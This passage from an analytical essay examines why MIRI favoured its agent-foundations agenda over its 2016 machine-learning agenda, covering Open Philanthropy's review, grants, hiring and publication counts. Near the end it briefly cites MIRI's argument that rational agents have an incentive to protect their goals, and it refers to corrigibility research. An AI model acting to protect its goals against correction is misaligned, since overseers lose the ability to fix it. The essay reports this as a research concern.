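The publication list reflects the change, and neither agenda describes MIRI's main work now. After two mathematical papers by Garrabrant and others in 2021, MIRI lists nothing for 2022 or 2023. All seven papers from 2024 and 2025 are about governance, including ways to verify international agreements, the technical means of halting dangerous AI work, and a proposed treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. As of July 2026, the list had no newer entries.

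### Why expecting AI sooner didn't save the 2016 agenda

MIRI observed in 2017 that shorter timelines put more weight on scenarios in which AGI resembles present-day machine learning. It still cut back the 2016 agenda, which was designed for those scenarios.

On average, MIRI's researchers had become only moderately more confident that somebody would build AGI by 2035. They disagreed about timelines, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would. This was a reason to hurry, but not to abandon all the work that assumed more time.

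More importantly, MIRI thought it was better to look for an alternative to gradient descent than to try to align AI built with it. Soares argued in 2018 that even great progress in making current systems more robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align in practice. If he was right, the prospect of getting such an AGI soon was a reason to look for an alternative, as MIRI did. MIRI also hired software engineers to test ideas in code, so it did move closer to practical AI work, though not through the problems in the 2016 agenda.

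This explains the decision but does less to justify it. Soares accepted in the same post that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, MIRI's work would matter mostly where it could be applied directly to deep-learning systems. He also said the new optimization methods weren't going to sort pictures of cats any time soon. The new research therefore depended on AI coming late enough for developers to adopt a different foundation. If AI came sooner, the kind of work MIRI had just cut back would have been more useful, provided somebody could make progress on it.

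### Open Philanthropy's review and grants

Donor preferences do not seem to explain the focus on agent foundations, since MIRI's largest institutional donor, Open Philanthropy, preferred the machine-learning agenda. The unfavorable outside reviews that Dewey mentioned were part of a larger evaluation by Open Philanthropy in 2016. It covered five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy, four of them on logical uncertainty. Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and one or two outside academics read each of the four written papers. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying whether the agenda was relevant to AI risk at all.

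Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on the 2014 agenda and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. Its advisers judged the reviewed work, taken together, to be roughly what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

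MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they didn't have time for enough discussion. That makes the reviews less damaging to MIRI's case, but it also means that outsiders couldn't easily check MIRI's high opinion of its own results. Open Philanthropy called its own judgment of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative. Its most optimistic adviser was Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest.

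The Open Philanthropy Project gave MIRI \$500,000. It had considered giving \$1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It decided to give something partly because some of MIRI's staff had started on a machine-learning agenda, which it thought it might rate more highly than agent foundations. But it wasn't confident that MIRI would add much in a field where many others had more experience.

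So MIRI had a financial reason to favor the 2016 agenda, but it cut that agenda back anyway. It doesn't seem to have lost money as a result. Open Philanthropy awarded it \$3.75 million in 2017 and paid \$1.25 million of it that year, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI raised more than \$5.8 million in total that year, about 42% of it from donors who gave cryptocurrency or had profited from it. With so much money from other sources, MIRI could follow its own judgment.

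### What best explains the imbalance

The 2014 agenda had a head start. MIRI dates its first version to 23 December 2014, about 19 months before the 2016 agenda came out, but the work began earlier. MIRI turned to full-time technical research in 2013 and lists 11 papers published that year on logic, decision theory and trust in successors. The head start explains much of the total for 2014 to 2018, because 18 of the 30 papers on highly reliable agent design date from 2014 and 2015. It doesn't explain why error tolerance and value specification got so little attention in those years, since they were part of the same agenda.

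The selection criteria better explain MIRI's published work in that period, since they favored highly reliable agent design. Soares's remark that value specification was a low priority in 2015 fits this. The criteria explain less from 2016 onward, when MIRI had decided that machine-learning problems deserved half its time.

MIRI's researchers also had the right training for the older agenda. Soares wrote that until MIRI had the new research directions, it only knew how to speed up its work with a rather unusual "breed of mathematician". MIRI had chosen these people for the work, so their training can't explain why it chose the work, but it can explain why the choice was hard to reverse. Most of the papers Taylor and Critch wrote in 2016 and 2017 were about logic, prediction and decision theory.

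Other groups were taking up machine-learning safety at the same time, which by MIRI's own criteria gave it a reason to leave that work to them. In 2016, MIRI pointed to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, to work by Russell and his students, and to DeepMind's collaboration with Armstrong's institute. It thought that without MIRI almost nobody would work on the most long-term and poorly understood parts of the problem. In one case another group took over quite directly. MIRI had a \$75,000 grant for a corrigibility project with Russell and a new postdoctoral researcher, but nobody filled the post in time. Russell then received a much larger grant from Open Philanthropy to start a center for such research at Berkeley. But MIRI launched its machine-learning agenda after most of these developments, and it didn't mention competition when it explained why it cut the agenda back.

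MIRI's beliefs about coherent agents explain this record least well. As far as the two agendas show, those beliefs hardly changed between 2014 and 2016, while the share of time MIRI planned to spend on machine learning rose from nothing to half. MIRI doesn't give them as a reason for the 2017 cutback either. On its research page, MIRI argues that rational agents have an incentive to protect their goals, but it uses this to explain the need for error tolerance. It defends highly reliable agent design on the ground that people should be able to understand why an AI system acts as it does. If MIRI's views on coherence had determined how it spent its time, it should have published more work on corrigibility than it did.

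MIRI's policy of not publishing affects the total number of publications more than the balance between the two agendas. MIRI listed 43 of the 52 publications under 2014 to 2016, before it began to keep much of its research private. Afterward, it withheld work on the older agenda as well. In 2018, Soares said he had found a solution to the original tiling agents problem and that a paper on it would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", but that he wasn't putting much time into papers any more.

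The remaining explanations for what happened in 2016 and 2017 are tractability and departures, which are hard to separate. Researchers may have left because the problems weren't yielding results, or the problems may have looked intractable because so few people stayed to work on them. Soares's low predictions of March 2017 don't help separate the two, since he based them on both difficulty and researcher hours. The program was small enough that either could have ended it. MIRI had hired LaVictoire, Taylor and Critch in 2015 and Carey in 2016, and since Armstrong was at Oxford, these four were the only full-time employees it had assigned mainly to the 2016 agenda. Meanwhile, the older agenda was gaining researchers and had a new theorem for them to build on.
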